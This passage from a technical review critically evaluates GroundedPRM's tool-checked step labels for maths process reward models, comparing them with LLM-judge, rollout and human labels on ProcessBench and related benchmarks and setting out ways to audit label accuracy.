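Overruling the tool helps when the tool is wrong. Suppose it rejects √(x²) = x because the query doesn't say that x is a length, but the rest of the solution passes and reaches the right answer. A positive Q then overrules the rejection, so the valid step isn't labelled as an error.

The same formula can also give a real mistake a positive score. Suppose the solver expands 2(3x − 7) as 6x − 7 in the first step, notices in the second step that something is wrong, corrects it and finishes with x = 14. The later steps pass and the answer is correct, so the mistake also gets Q = +0.5, and the formula can't distinguish this case from the length example.

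Rollout labelling has the same weakness, and *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) proposes a remedy. A language model reads each continuation that reached the right answer and looks for a later step that explicitly corrects the step being labelled. If it finds one, that continuation counts as a failure for the earlier step. A developer using GroundedPRM could similarly ignore the outcome when labelling a step that the solver had to undo to reach it.

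### Which result becomes the label

It isn't clear whether the step with v = −1 and Q = +0.5 is labelled right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues say in their description of the reward model that the labels give the sign of the combined reward, so the step would be labelled right. But when they describe the training data, they say that each step's label follows the tool check and that the combined reward scores the full solution, so the step would be labelled wrong.

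The instructions for Zhang and colleagues' released code don't settle the question. They describe running `extract_path.py` to take samples from the search tree and `construct.py` to build the training set, but they don't give the labelling rule. Anyone who reuses the pipeline should check both scripts before trusting either description.

The experiments fit labels based on the combined reward better than labels based on the tool's checks alone. Zhang and colleagues compare the full method with a version that uses tool checks "without considering global trajectory outcomes". If the full method also took its labels straight from the tool, both versions would label any given solution identically and could differ only in which solutions they contained.

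Both descriptions could also be true of the finished data. Each label comes with a written explanation based on the tool's feedback, and the researchers kept only explanations that agreed with their labels. For the disputed step, the explanation would presumably give reasons why the step is wrong, while the combined reward marked it right. If the filter removed every such conflict, the remaining labels would match both the tool check and the sign of the reward. The outcome could then remove some of the tool's verdicts from the data but never reverse them. This is only a guess about the pipeline, but the design would be sensible. It would remove some correct steps that the tool wrongly rejected, though it would also lose real mistakes that the solver later fixed.

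### Filtering and written explanations

After the search, Zhang and colleagues filtered out incomplete, inconsistent and unverifiable solutions, leaving about 40,000 samples. The paper doesn't report the number before filtering, so the tool's coverage can't be calculated. Because one uncheckable step can rule out a whole solution, the remaining samples are probably skewed towards short, algebraic solutions, though the tree search offsets this a little by exploring weaker paths as well as the best ones.

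Each remaining sample contains the problem, the reasoning steps, their labels and the explanations. Zhang and colleagues trained the reward model to write both an explanation and a label. In their published examples, the explanation comes first and the label comes at the end.

When the model output labels directly, without first writing an explanation, its average F1 on ProcessBench fell from 39.7 to 28.8. But this model had learned to reason before answering, so the drop doesn't show that training on explanations works better than training on labels alone. Testing that would require a second model trained only on labels.

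### What the signal ablation isolates

Zhang and colleagues also trained versions of GroundedPRM with one of the two signals removed. These are the F1 scores on the four parts of ProcessBench:

| Training signal | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool checks and final answers | 43.4 | 47.0 | 33.8 | 34.4 | 39.7 |
| Tool checks only | 40.1 | 42.3 | 28.3 | 29.2 | 35.0 |
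| Final answers only | 1.4 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the score of 1.7 to misplaced credit, which also distorts rollout labels. Other models trained from outcomes have the same problem but score far higher. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, a model trained by copying the final result onto every step averages 37.6. Jia and colleagues tested six methods that learn from final answers, some through rollouts, on two base models, and the averages ranged from 21.8 to 40.2.

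The way ProcessBench calculates F1 explains part of the gap. F1 is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. A harmonic mean can't be lower than the smaller of the two accuracies, so an F1 of 1.0 means that the model scored 1% or less on at least one of them. A model that approves nearly everything would score about this low. If it passed 98% of correct solutions but located the error in only 0.9% of flawed ones, its F1 would be about 1.8. A model that rejects the first step of nearly every solution would also score close to zero, because it would pass almost no correct ones. The paper doesn't report the two accuracies for this version, so either explanation is possible.

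Jia and colleagues describe a similar collapse in their early experiments. They trained a model to predict the final result from its single most suspicious prefix, and it learned to evaluate only the complete solution, giving every earlier prefix the same uninformative score. Something like this may have happened to the outcome-only GroundedPRM. Whatever the cause, 1.7 looks like the result of a failed training run. It is poor evidence that final answers carry no information about steps, and the gap between 1.7 and 39.7 shouldn't be read as the tool's contribution.

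The gap between 35.0 and 39.7 is more informative. It suggests that adding final answers to tool checks helps, and helps more on the two olympiad-level sets (more than 5 points each) than on GSM8K (3.3 points). The full method also reached 35.0 with 10,000 training samples. If the tool-only version used all 40,000, adding final answers raised the score about as much as quadrupling the data did. But the paper doesn't report the tool-only version's sample count or whether both versions learned from the same solutions. The reward also steers the search, so removing a signal may have changed the solutions as well as their labels.

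None of these versions isolates the effect of Wolfram Alpha, because "tool checks only" still includes the judgement of the language model that reads Wolfram Alpha's answers. Measuring what the tool adds would require running the same search with the same language model but without Wolfram Alpha, and the paper does not include that comparison.

### Keeping the two signals apart

GroundedPRM adds the check result to the outcome, so one can cancel the other. A developer can also train on both without merging them into a single number.

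*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* does this with the break and repair probabilities. Training compares each step label with pₜ for that step or, if a solution has only a final-answer label, compares that label with pₜ after the last step. The last value depends on all the earlier ones, so the outcome influences them without becoming a label for any particular step. The model averaged 58.3 on ProcessBench with step labels alone, 56.2 with outcomes alone, and 65.8 with both.

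Jia and colleagues use outcomes alone, but they also avoid copying them onto steps. Their model gives each prefix a probability pₜ of containing an error (the reverse of the pₜ above) and combines these into one prediction for the whole solution:

prediction = Σ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σ exp(pⱼ/α).

Prefixes that look more suspicious get more weight, and the constant α controls how sharply the weight concentrates on them. When α is near zero, nearly all the weight goes to the most suspicious prefix, which is the setting that collapsed. A very large α gives every prefix equal weight. With α = 1, their best model averaged 40.2 without any tool checks, slightly above GroundedPRM, though it used a different base model and different training data.

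For tool-checked data, the first of these designs is attractive because it also handles unchecked steps. The developer can label the steps the tool checked with its verdicts, leave the others blank, and apply the known answer only at the end. However, the step labels in the published experiment came from people, and tool labels would bring their own errors. If the tool wrongly rejects a step in a solution that ends correctly, the model can fit both labels only by learning to predict a correction between that step and the end, even though the solver never made one.

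## How tool-checked labels compare with an LLM judge's labels

A developer can use one prompt to ask a strong language model to mark each step right or wrong. Checking the steps with a tool takes more work because the developer has to extract claims, write queries and interpret the results. That extra work is worthwhile only if the tool-checked labels are more accurate than the language model's, cheaper, or wrong in different places.

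The cleanest test would be to label the same solutions with tools and with an LLM judge, then train the same reward model on each set of labels. Zhang and colleagues compared GroundedPRM's labels with human labels at equal sample sizes, but not with a judge's. The evidence therefore has to come from studies of related questions.

### The case for the tool

A CAS that multiplies 2³ by 7 gets 56 every time, however confidently the solution states 168.

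Tool checks are also more independent of the solver than an LLM judge is. The solver and the judge are both language models trained on much the same text, so they may make the same mistakes. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) proposes a scale for what different checking methods can guarantee. On that scale, the result of running code or simplifying an expression counts as an independent reference, but an answer from another language model doesn't, because the two models' errors may be correlated.

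A tool check is only as independent of the solver as the query it runs. If the language model that writes the query misreads the problem in the same way as the solver, the tool returns a correct result for the wrong problem.

### The case for the judge

An LLM judge reads the whole problem, so it can mark a step as wrong for using the wrong method even if the algebra is correct. If a triangle's sides of 5 and 12 meet at 60°, the judge can mark the use of Pythagoras' theorem as wrong before any calculation, because the theorem requires a right angle. It can do the same when a solution uses momentum where a physics problem calls for kinetic energy. The judge doesn't need steps translated into formal queries, so it avoids the errors that happen when a translation drops parentheses or an assumption.

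It also gives a verdict on every step, including the prose steps that a tool mostly skips.

An LLM judge can be swapped for a better model with almost no change to the labelling procedure. Better models also improve tool checks, since a language model usually extracts the claims and writes the queries, but they don't improve the algebra, which is already exact.

### Three steps that GPT-4o accepted

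Zhang and colleagues illustrate the weakness of LLM judges with three wrong steps that GPT-4o approved: the quiz total, the halved sum of products and the fraction 26/41. GPT-4o's replies show how it went wrong.

The solver left the last of the nine quiz scores out of its total of 570. GPT-4o listed all nine scores, wrote "= 570" after them and accepted the step.

GPT-4o can make up a reason for an unjustified step, which a CAS can't do. The solver had no reason to halve the sum of 210, but GPT-4o claimed that dividing by 2 accounts for each pair being counted twice, although each of the six products appears only once.

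In the last case, the fraction's denominator must also exceed its numerator by 15. GPT-4o first wrote, incorrectly, that 21 and 36 don't differ by 15. It then accepted 26/41, which is above the upper limit of 4/7.

These are selected examples, so they give no error rate. The paper compares GPT-4o's replies with those of the trained GroundedPRM model, which judges steps without Wolfram Alpha. In the quiz example, GroundedPRM adds the scores one at a time, in words, until it reaches 630. This language model, with 7 billion parameters, caught all three mistakes by working through them at length, so the examples may be as much evidence for careful checking as for using a CAS.

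Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba, a different group from the GroundedPRM team, tested GPT-4o on ProcessBench in January 2025. It found the first error in 70.0% of the flawed GSM8K solutions and 45.2% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones, with an average F1 of 61.9. o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, found 88.9% and 74.8%, with an average F1 of 87.9. GroundedPRM appeared nine months later, so GPT-4o was already a weak example of what LLM judges could do.

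### Reward models trained on judge labels

The Alibaba team also compared labels by training models on them. They took 860,000 solutions and labelled every step twice, once with rollouts and once with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as judge. They then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each set, and on about 264,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K. These are the F1 scores on ProcessBench:

| Source of labels | Samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
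|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The comparison between rollouts and the judge is fair because both used the same solutions. The judge's labels worked much better than the rollout labels on olympiad-level problems but worse on GSM8K. Human labels did best overall, with less than a third of the data.

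The model trained on the judge's labels was lenient. It passed between 95% and 99% of the correct solutions in each part of the test, but located the error in only 22% to 44% of the flawed ones. One would expect this result if the judge had labelled many wrong steps as correct. A CAS should help most with these steps, because its checks don't depend on how fluently a step is written.

The ranking reversed when the models picked the best of eight solutions. The rollout model averaged 65.9%, the judge model 65.3% and the human-label model 64.9%. The differences are small, and this test counts only final answers, so it doesn't penalise a model for choosing a solution that reaches the correct answer through a flawed step.

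#### Keeping only the labels that agree

The team then combined two of the methods, keeping a solution only if the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the error was. This kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A model trained on those did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the rollout labels.

Agreement filtering probably works because the two methods fail for different reasons, so they are wrong together less often than either is alone. However, it discards 60% of the data and requires producing both sets of labels. It also needs known answers for the rollouts.

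Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained with this recipe, averages 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 61.2 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the much larger judge that labelled its training data. A reward model can therefore outperform its judge if another signal removes enough of the judge's mistakes.

GroundedPRM has the highest score, 39.7, in its table of models trained on automatic labels. But the table leaves out the Alibaba model's 73.5, even though Zhang and colleagues took all their baseline scores from the same Alibaba paper, so GroundedPRM's lead isn't evidence that tool-checked labels beat a judge's. The gap between 39.7 and 73.5 doesn't measure label quality either, because the Alibaba model started from a version of Qwen specialised for mathematics and the team had far more data. In a larger run, for instance, they kept 1.5 million of 3 million samples after filtering.

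#### Spending more computation on the judge

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, removed the need for known answers as well. They had Qwen2.5-14B write eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems and Qwen3-32B check each solution 16 times, which comes to about a million checks for 64,000 solutions. They took the majority verdict on each step, then randomly chose one of the solution's written checks that matched the majority on every step and used it as a training example.

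A 14-billion-parameter reward model trained on these labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench. The score was 63.9 when the judge checked each solution only once, and 66.4 when it checked once but could see the correct final answer. However, the researchers found that seeing the answer also led the judge to approve flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and to reject sound steps in solutions that didn't. GroundedPRM's combined reward carries a similar risk.

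The labels also worked in reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks when trained with rewards from a version of the reward model that explains its verdicts, compared with 43.9% when trained with rewards based on known answers.

To check the labels directly, the researchers marked 788 steps themselves without seeing the judge's verdicts. The consensus agreed with them on 89% of steps, a large improvement on the 76% for a single check. If every check had an independent 24% chance of being wrong on each step, the majority of 16 would be right about 98% of the time. The consensus fell short of that, probably because the judge repeated many of its mistakes across checks, although some of the disagreements may be errors by the human annotators. More votes can't remove a mistake that the judge makes most of the time, but a tool that computes the answer by another route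 can.

### Judges that can use tools

A developer can combine the two by letting the judge call a tool. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* Their judges compared two complete answers and picked the better one. If an answer involved mathematics, the system ran code to check it, and a language model read the results before choosing.

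The results were mixed. In one test, the researchers took 116 GSM8K problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve and paired each wrong answer with the correct one. The judges with tools chose correctly about 56% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs the difference could be chance. A judge without tools did better when its prompt told it to write its own answer first.

On RewardMATH, a set of 483 problems, tools raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 75.4% to 92.8% with a simple prompt and from 87.9% to 92.6% with a more detailed one. The figures with tools come from a single run.

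The difference may arise because the researchers chose GSM8K problems that GPT-4o had failed, then had GPT-4o decide what to check and how to interpret the results. If it misread a word problem while solving it, it could easily write code based on the same misreading and take the output as confirmation. When the researchers just turned on code execution and web search in GPT-4o's standard interface, its judgements didn't improve noticeably on any of four data sets.

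MATH-VF, the system in which Zhou and Zhang have a model rewrite solutions formally, is closer to step labelling. DeepSeek-V3 does both the rewriting and the checking, with help from SymPy and Z3. Zhou and Zhang report that the system could correctly formalise and verify more than 90% of the statements in solutions to MATH500 problems, a much higher share than text patterns are likely to reach. They then compared MATH-VF with DeepSeek-V3 judging the ordinary text without tools. The last two columns show how often each correctly decided whether a solution contained an error:

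| Model that wrote the solutions | Its own accuracy | Judge without tools | MATH-VF |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 80.2% | 90.6% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.5% | 89.5% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.6% | 87.9% | 92.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.3% | 89.3% | 94.3% |

The largest gain came when DeepSeek-V3 judged its own solutions. Without tools it scored 89.5%, no better than if it had approved every solution, assuming a solution counts as correct when its answer is correct. This fits the argument that a judge is least reliable on mistakes it would make itself. But this is only one result, and tools weren't the only difference, because MATH-VF also breaks the solution into smaller statements and shows the judge only the premises each one needs.

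On ProcessBench, MATH-VF averaged 74.1 without any training for the task. The Alibaba team's 72-billion-parameter reward model, which was trained for it, averaged 78.3. MATH-VF was slightly ahead on OlympiadBench (76.1 against 74.3) and well behind on GSM8K (77.2 against 87.3). Neither reached the 87.9 that o1-mini had scored with no tools and no special training, so at least on this test, using a better judge improved the score more than adding tools to a weaker one.

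Checking can do harm if the steps around it are unreliable. Yin built a system in which a language model splits a problem into parts and solves them, SymPy checks the results, and the model combines them into an answer. The SymPy checker passed all 42 of its tests, but the full system solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the language model alone solved all 20 each time.

This experiment measures solving rather than labelling, and a checker has no errors to find when the solver makes none. The failures are still relevant to labelling. The language model sometimes sent SymPy the wrong subproblem, and sometimes changed a verified result while assembling the final answer. SymPy did catch some real errors, including a discriminant that the model gave as 16m + 12 instead of 8m − 4.

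### How good judges are now

ProcessBench is becoming too easy to distinguish the best judges from one another. Its scores also depend on the prompt and settings. For example, o1-mini's score of 87.9 from early 2025 is higher than the 79.8 to 84.9 that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues reported for four commercial models in 2026.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides a harder test. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to recent olympiad problems, and mathematicians labelled all 1,860 steps in 200 of them. The mathematicians marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake, or lacked sufficient justification. Under these strict rules, 780 steps were wrong.

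The main score works like ProcessBench's F1, but combines the share of right steps that the judge accepts with the share of wrong steps that it rejects. GPT-5 scored 85.8 and GPT-4.1, also from 2025, scored 24.7. The two rates can be worked out from the main score and their ordinary average, which the paper also gives. GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the right steps but rejected only about 14% of the wrong ones. GPT-5's rates were about 94% and 79%, presumably in the same order.

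The open model gpt-oss-120b scored much higher with longer reasoning, rising from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. This supports the suspicion that GPT-4o's short replies were part of the problem in the GroundedPRM examples.

The evidence that judges share the solver's errors is less clear here. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in any other model's. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may have been harder to spot.

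In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on the same steps. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5. When Opus 4.6 flagged a step as wrong, it was right 82% of the time, but it missed 37.5% of the wrong steps. Newer models have since replaced all three, but a newer model isn't automatically a better judge. With the original Hard2Verify prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, slightly below GPT-5. Some of the remaining errors may be disagreements about how much justification a step needs.

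The researchers also tested a jury of three copies of gpt-oss-120b. Each copy listed the errors it found, and the copies then debated them under a moderator. The jury scored 82.3, 13 points above its best single member. Part of that gain made up for its members' lower solo scores, since the same model had scored 74.6 alone with a simpler prompt in Pandit and colleagues' test.

Voting on individual steps had worked for ScalePRM, but here it found only 38% to 63% of the wrong steps, depending on the jury. Rahman's team had asked for a verdict on every step, whereas these jurors listed only the errors they noticed and often didn't cite exactly the same steps. Pooling every juror's objections gave most of the benefit of a debate.

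A debating jury cost about 6 cents per solution, compared with 40 cents for Opus 4.6 alone. At those rates, labelling 40,000 solutions would cost about $2,500 with the jury and $15,800 with Opus. These rates are for olympiad proofs, which are long, so school problems should cost less. An open-weight jury also avoids the terms of use that limit training on a commercial model's output, much as SymPy avoids Wolfram's terms.

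Judges still object to many solutions that reach the right answer. Wang and colleagues had a jury of four open models read 1,920 solutions to problems from AIME 2026, a school competition. The jury flagged 372 of the 384 solutions with wrong answers, but also 505 of the 1,536 with right ones. Some of those 505 surely contain real mistakes that didn't affect the answer, but nobody checked how many.

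Its explanations helped the model that wrote the flagged solutions when it tried again. The model got 76.2% right with the explanations and 71.2% when told only which steps were wrong.

In *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (March 2026), GPT-5 accepted 97.1% of the correct GSM8K solutions but located the first error in only 4.8% of the flawed ones. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's 70.0% on flawed GSM8K solutions in the Alibaba test, or with GPT-5's own results on olympiad proofs. The set-up probably explains the discrepancy. For example, the scores would follow this pattern if the model and the answer key numbered the steps differently. The result deserves little weight unless someone reproduces it.

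Zhang and colleagues' 2025 case against judges is therefore much weaker now. A developer today wouldn't choose GPT-4o, and a good reasoning model should rarely accept a wrong sum of nine numbers. Leading judges still miss at least a fifth of the wrong steps in olympiad proofs, and in some cases a third or more, but a CAS wouldn't catch many of these either. In one of Pandit's examples, an open model accepted a general claim that the solver had proved for only one input. In another, it accepted a proof by cases that left out a case. A CAS could help only after someone had written down the general claim or the full list of cases.

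A CAS still gives exact results for long calculations and large numbers, and it uses very little compute. Its errors are also mostly unlike an LLM judge's, which is the most important of these advantages if the developer uses both.

### Combining the two

Agreement filtering should work for tools and judges as it did for rollouts and judges. In the invented collection from the discussion of unchecked steps, the tool gives a verdict on 5,500 right steps and 500 wrong ones. It falsely rejects 2% of the right steps and catches 90% of the wrong ones. Suppose a judge labels the same steps, falsely rejects 5% of the right ones and catches 80% of the wrong ones, and that its errors are independent of the tool's.

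| | Right steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 5,120 | 10 |
| Both reject | 6 | 360 |
| They disagree | 374 | 130 |

With the tool alone, 19.6% of the "wrong" labels were false. The figure fell to 1.6% when both the tool and the LLM judge had to reject a step, because both would have to make a mistake on the same correct step. The two methods disagreed on 504 steps, or about 8%.

Discarding the steps on which the tool and the judge disagree would lose 130 of the 500 real mistakes, including many of the hardest to catch, so these steps are worth checking again. If the tool has refuted a calculation and the query matches the step, the step is wrong even if the judge accepted it. But when the judge rejects a step because of a premise or method that the query never tested, the tool's result doesn't show whether the judge is right.

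This calculation is weakest in assuming that the two methods make errors independently. If the same language model writes the tool's queries and acts as the judge, a single misreading can give both methods the same wrong label. Using different models for these two jobs, and a third to write the solutions, reduces that risk. The 4,000 steps that the tool couldn't check will have only the judge's label, so the developer should record the source of each label and measure accuracy separately for the two groups.

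The published scores for judges don't separate arithmetic slips from gaps in an argument, so the judge column below is an estimate based on the results and examples above.

| Type of error | Example | Tool check | LLM judge | When to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Nine quiz scores add up to 570 | Catches it if the query has the right numbers | Good models usually catch it, less reliably in long calculations | Rarely needed; the tool is enough once the numbers are right |
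| Algebra | 2(3x − 7) = 6x − 7 | Catches it if the query has the right assumptions | Good models usually catch it | When the tool rejects a step, so that the judge can look for a missing assumption |
| Missing case | x² = 4, so x = 2 | Catches it only with a completeness query that the tool can solve in full | Catches simple cases, often misses them in hard proofs | Whenever a step claims to list every solution: the judge states the claim and the tool tests it |
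| False premise | Using Pythagoras' theorem when the angle is 60° | Misses it unless the query starts from the facts in the problem | Often catches it | When a calculation depends on the premise: the judge checks the premise and the tool does the calculation |
| Invalid inference | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | Misses it if the conclusion happens to be true | Often catches it, but may invent a justification | When the step uses a general rule that the tool can test on other numbers |
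| Misread problem | Using the price of two tickets as the price of one | Misses it, because every calculation can still be correct | Often catches it, unless it misreads the problem in the same way | Little to gain; a second judge from another developer is more useful |

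## Testing the labels and the reward model trained on them

When a reward model does badly on a test, its training labels may be wrong, or it may have learned badly from correct ones. The score alone doesn't show which, so a developer should check a sample of the labels by hand before training and test the finished model separately.

### Auditing the labels

The audit compares a sample of the tool's verdicts with people's judgements. In the invented collection of 10,000 steps, the tool accepted 5,440 steps, rejected 560 and gave no verdict on 4,000. A random sample of 400 steps from the whole collection would include only about 22 rejected steps, too few to estimate how often a rejection is wrong. It is better to sample at random within each verdict, and within each type of claim where there are enough steps. The developer should also take at most one step from each solution, because steps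 in the same solution often share a mistake.

The annotators see the problem, the earlier steps and the step itself, but not the verdict, which could sway them. They also need to know what "right" means in the labels. Otherwise one annotator will accept "so x = 7" because it follows from the line above, and another will reject it because it is false.

The developer then reports coverage, false accepts and false rejects separately, because a single accuracy figure would hide the main problem in this collection. The tool correctly labelled 5,840 of the 6,000 steps it checked, or 97.3%, but about a fifth of the steps it labelled "wrong" were correct.

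If a share p of n sampled labels turns out to be false, the 95% margin of error is roughly

±1.96 √( p(1 − p) / n ).

With n = 400, the margin is ±2.1 percentage points if 5% of the labels are false and ±3.9 points if 20% are. But the 400 steps have to cover all three verdicts, and the table shows one way to divide them, with results typical of this collection. The intervals are exact binomial intervals because the formula is unreliable for small counts.

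| Tool's verdict | Steps in the collection | Steps sampled | What the annotators find | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 5,440 | 200 | 2 are wrong (1%) | 0.1% to 3.6% |
| Rejected | 560 | 100 | 20 are right (20%) | 12.7% to 29.2% |
| No verdict | 4,000 | 100 | 12 are wrong (12%) | 6.4% to 20.0% |

The interval for accepted steps corresponds to between 7 and 194 missed errors in the collection. Since the tool correctly rejected about 450 wrong steps, it may have caught anywhere from 70% to 98% of the wrong steps it checked, and the true figure is 90%.

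Results for each type of claim are even less precise. If 4 of 20 rejected logarithm steps turn out to be right, the interval runs from 6% to 44%. A sample that small is enough to reveal a badly broken query template, but not to rank the types of claim.

### Planting errors

Planted errors give a better estimate of how many mistakes the tool catches. The developer takes steps that annotators have confirmed as correct, introduces one mistake into each, and reruns the whole procedure from claim extraction to verdict. If the tool rejects 180 of 200 altered steps, the confidence interval for the catch rate is 85% to 94%, much narrower than the 70% to 98% from the random sample.

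The weakness of planted errors is that they may be easier to catch than natural ones. A flipped sign is easier to plant and detect than a false premise or a missing case. The developer should report the catch rate for each type of error, because a large number of flipped signs can raise the average.

A developer can also run the tool on some of the steps in PRM800K, which contains natural errors that people have already labelled. ProcessBench would work too, but a developer who uses it to improve the queries can no longer treat it as an independent test of the reward model. Zheng and colleagues took a similar precaution by removing every problem that also appears in ProcessBench before they trained a model on PRM800K.

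### When the annotators disagree

Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. The ProcessBench annotators had passed an exam for the job, but they hesitated so often over hard problems that the researchers gave them reference solutions. Even then, they couldn't agree on about 30% of the solutions, which the researchers discarded. Among the flawed solutions the researchers kept, the first three annotators had agreed on 66.7% for GSM8K problems and 47.8% for Omni-MATH problems. Among the correct ones, they had agreed on 95.9% and 80.1%.

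Those annotators had to find the first error in a whole solution, which leaves more room for disagreement than judging one step. An audit still needs at least two people to judge each step and a third to settle disputes. Disputed steps tend to be the hardest, so dropping them would make the labels look better than they are. Counting them first as right and then as wrong avoids this by giving a range. If 20 of the 100 rejected steps are clearly right and another 10 are disputed, between 20% and 30% of the rejections are false.

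Annotator errors matter most for the steps the tool accepted. If annotators wrongly mark 1% of correct steps as incorrect, they will report about 1% of accepted steps as false accepts even when the tool has made no mistakes. After the blind stage, someone should therefore recheck each apparent false accept with the tool's output in view.

### GroundedPRM's score on ProcessBench

Zhang and colleagues don't report an audit of this kind, so the evidence about their labels comes from the model trained on them. GroundedPRM, trained on 40,000 samples, scored an average F1 of 39.7 on ProcessBench. The best rollout-labelled model in their table, Math-Shepherd's, scored 31.5 after training on 445,000 samples.

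On the MATH part, GroundedPRM located the first error in 36.0% of flawed solutions, twice the 18.0% for Math-Shepherd's model. But it also faulted 32.5% of correct solutions, compared with 18.0% for Math-Shepherd's model. This tradeoff raises F1 when a model starts out finding few errors. A developer using the scores to discard flawed solutions might not want it, since about a third of the correct ones would be discarded too.

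The comparison also leaves out the model that GroundedPRM started from. Zheng and colleagues had tested that model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by simply prompting it to find the first error:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted | 47.3 | 34.6 | 32.7 | 32.6 | 36.8 |
| GroundedPRM | 43.4 | 47.0 | 33.8 | 34.4 | 39.7 |
| Math-Shepherd's model | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |

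Training raised the average by only about 3 points. Nearly all of the gain was on MATH, which also supplied the training problems, and the score on GSM8K fell. The version trained on tool checks alone averaged 35.0, slightly below the untrained model.

A 3-point gain is also hard to distinguish from noise. With test sets of this size, each average has a margin of about ±2 points from chance alone. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found in *Process Reward Models That Think* that changing a few words of the prompt could shift a prompted model's F1 by 3 to 4 points. Zheng and colleagues got an average of 32.6 from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by taking a majority vote over eight answers, and using that as the baseline would make the gain from training look larger. The 12-point gain on MATH is too big for these effects to explain, but there is little evidence that GroundedPRM improved on other kinds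 of problem.

### Tool labels and human labels at equal size

Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on equal numbers of samples from GroundedPRM's data and from PRM800K:

| Training samples | Human labels | GroundedPRM's labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 35.0 | 9.1 |
| 20,000 | 32.7 | 36.4 | 3.7 |
| 30,000 | 35.2 | 38.0 | 2.8 |
| 40,000 | 39.0 | 39.7 | 0.7 |

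The paper concludes that its labels provide better supervision, but their lead shrinks at every step and is well within the margin of error at 40,000 samples.

The 9-point lead at 10,000 samples probably has little to do with label accuracy. The untrained model averaged 36.8, so training on 10,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K made it much worse at the task, and the human labels are unlikely to be bad enough to explain that. The difference in format is a likelier cause. GroundedPRM's samples include a written explanation for every label, which suits a model that already answers in prose, whereas PRM800K has labels without explanations.

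Khalifa and colleagues show how much explanations can add to human labels. They had QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, write step-by-step checks of solutions from PRM800K. They kept only checks that agreed with the human label on every step and weren't too long, stopping at 1,000 checks, which covered about 8,000 step labels. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on these checks scored up to 8 F1 points higher on ProcessBench than a classifier built from the same base model and trained on all 712,000 labels.

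This suggests a way to use tool checks that needs fewer labels. A developer could have a model write many explanations and use the tool's verdicts to discard the bad ones. With only a few thousand labels, low coverage would matter less, and people could audit every label instead of a sample.

### Guided search

In Zhang and colleagues' guided search, the reward model picked each of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's steps from eight candidates. These are the average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks:

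| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One unguided attempt | 40.3% |
| Search guided by ReasonEval-7B, trained on human labels | 41.9% |
| Search guided by GroundedPRM | 42.4% |
| Any of eight unguided attempts is right | 58.6% |

GroundedPRM's average score is half a point higher than ReasonEval-7B's. Two of the benchmarks are very small, with 40 problems in AMC23 and 30 in AIME24, yet each counts for a sixth of the average. GroundedPRM's search solved two more AMC23 problems and one more AIME24 problem than ReasonEval's. Those three problems add 1.4 points to its average, nearly three times the lead.

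The published figures also contain a mistake. ReasonEval's six scores average 38.8%, not the reported 41.9%. Its scores on College Math and OlympiadBench are both given as 33.8%, so one of them may be a copying error. The six scores for the next-best model, EurusPRM-Stage2, do match its reported average of 41.1%.

GroundedPRM improves on a single unguided attempt by 2.1 points, about a ninth of the gap between that attempt's score and the ceiling of 58.6%. The ceiling is approximate because the search chooses among eight next steps rather than eight finished solutions.

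A majority vote, which needs no reward model, would be a more useful comparison. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) had the same Qwen model write eight solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. This gave 80.1% on MATH, compared with 74.8% for GroundedPRM's search. The two set-ups differ in detail, but the share of MATH problems with at least one correct solution in eight was similar, at 89.0% and 90.4%. On this evidence, a developer with enough computing power for eight attempts would do better to take a majority vote than to use GroundedPRM's search.

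### Errors in the written explanations

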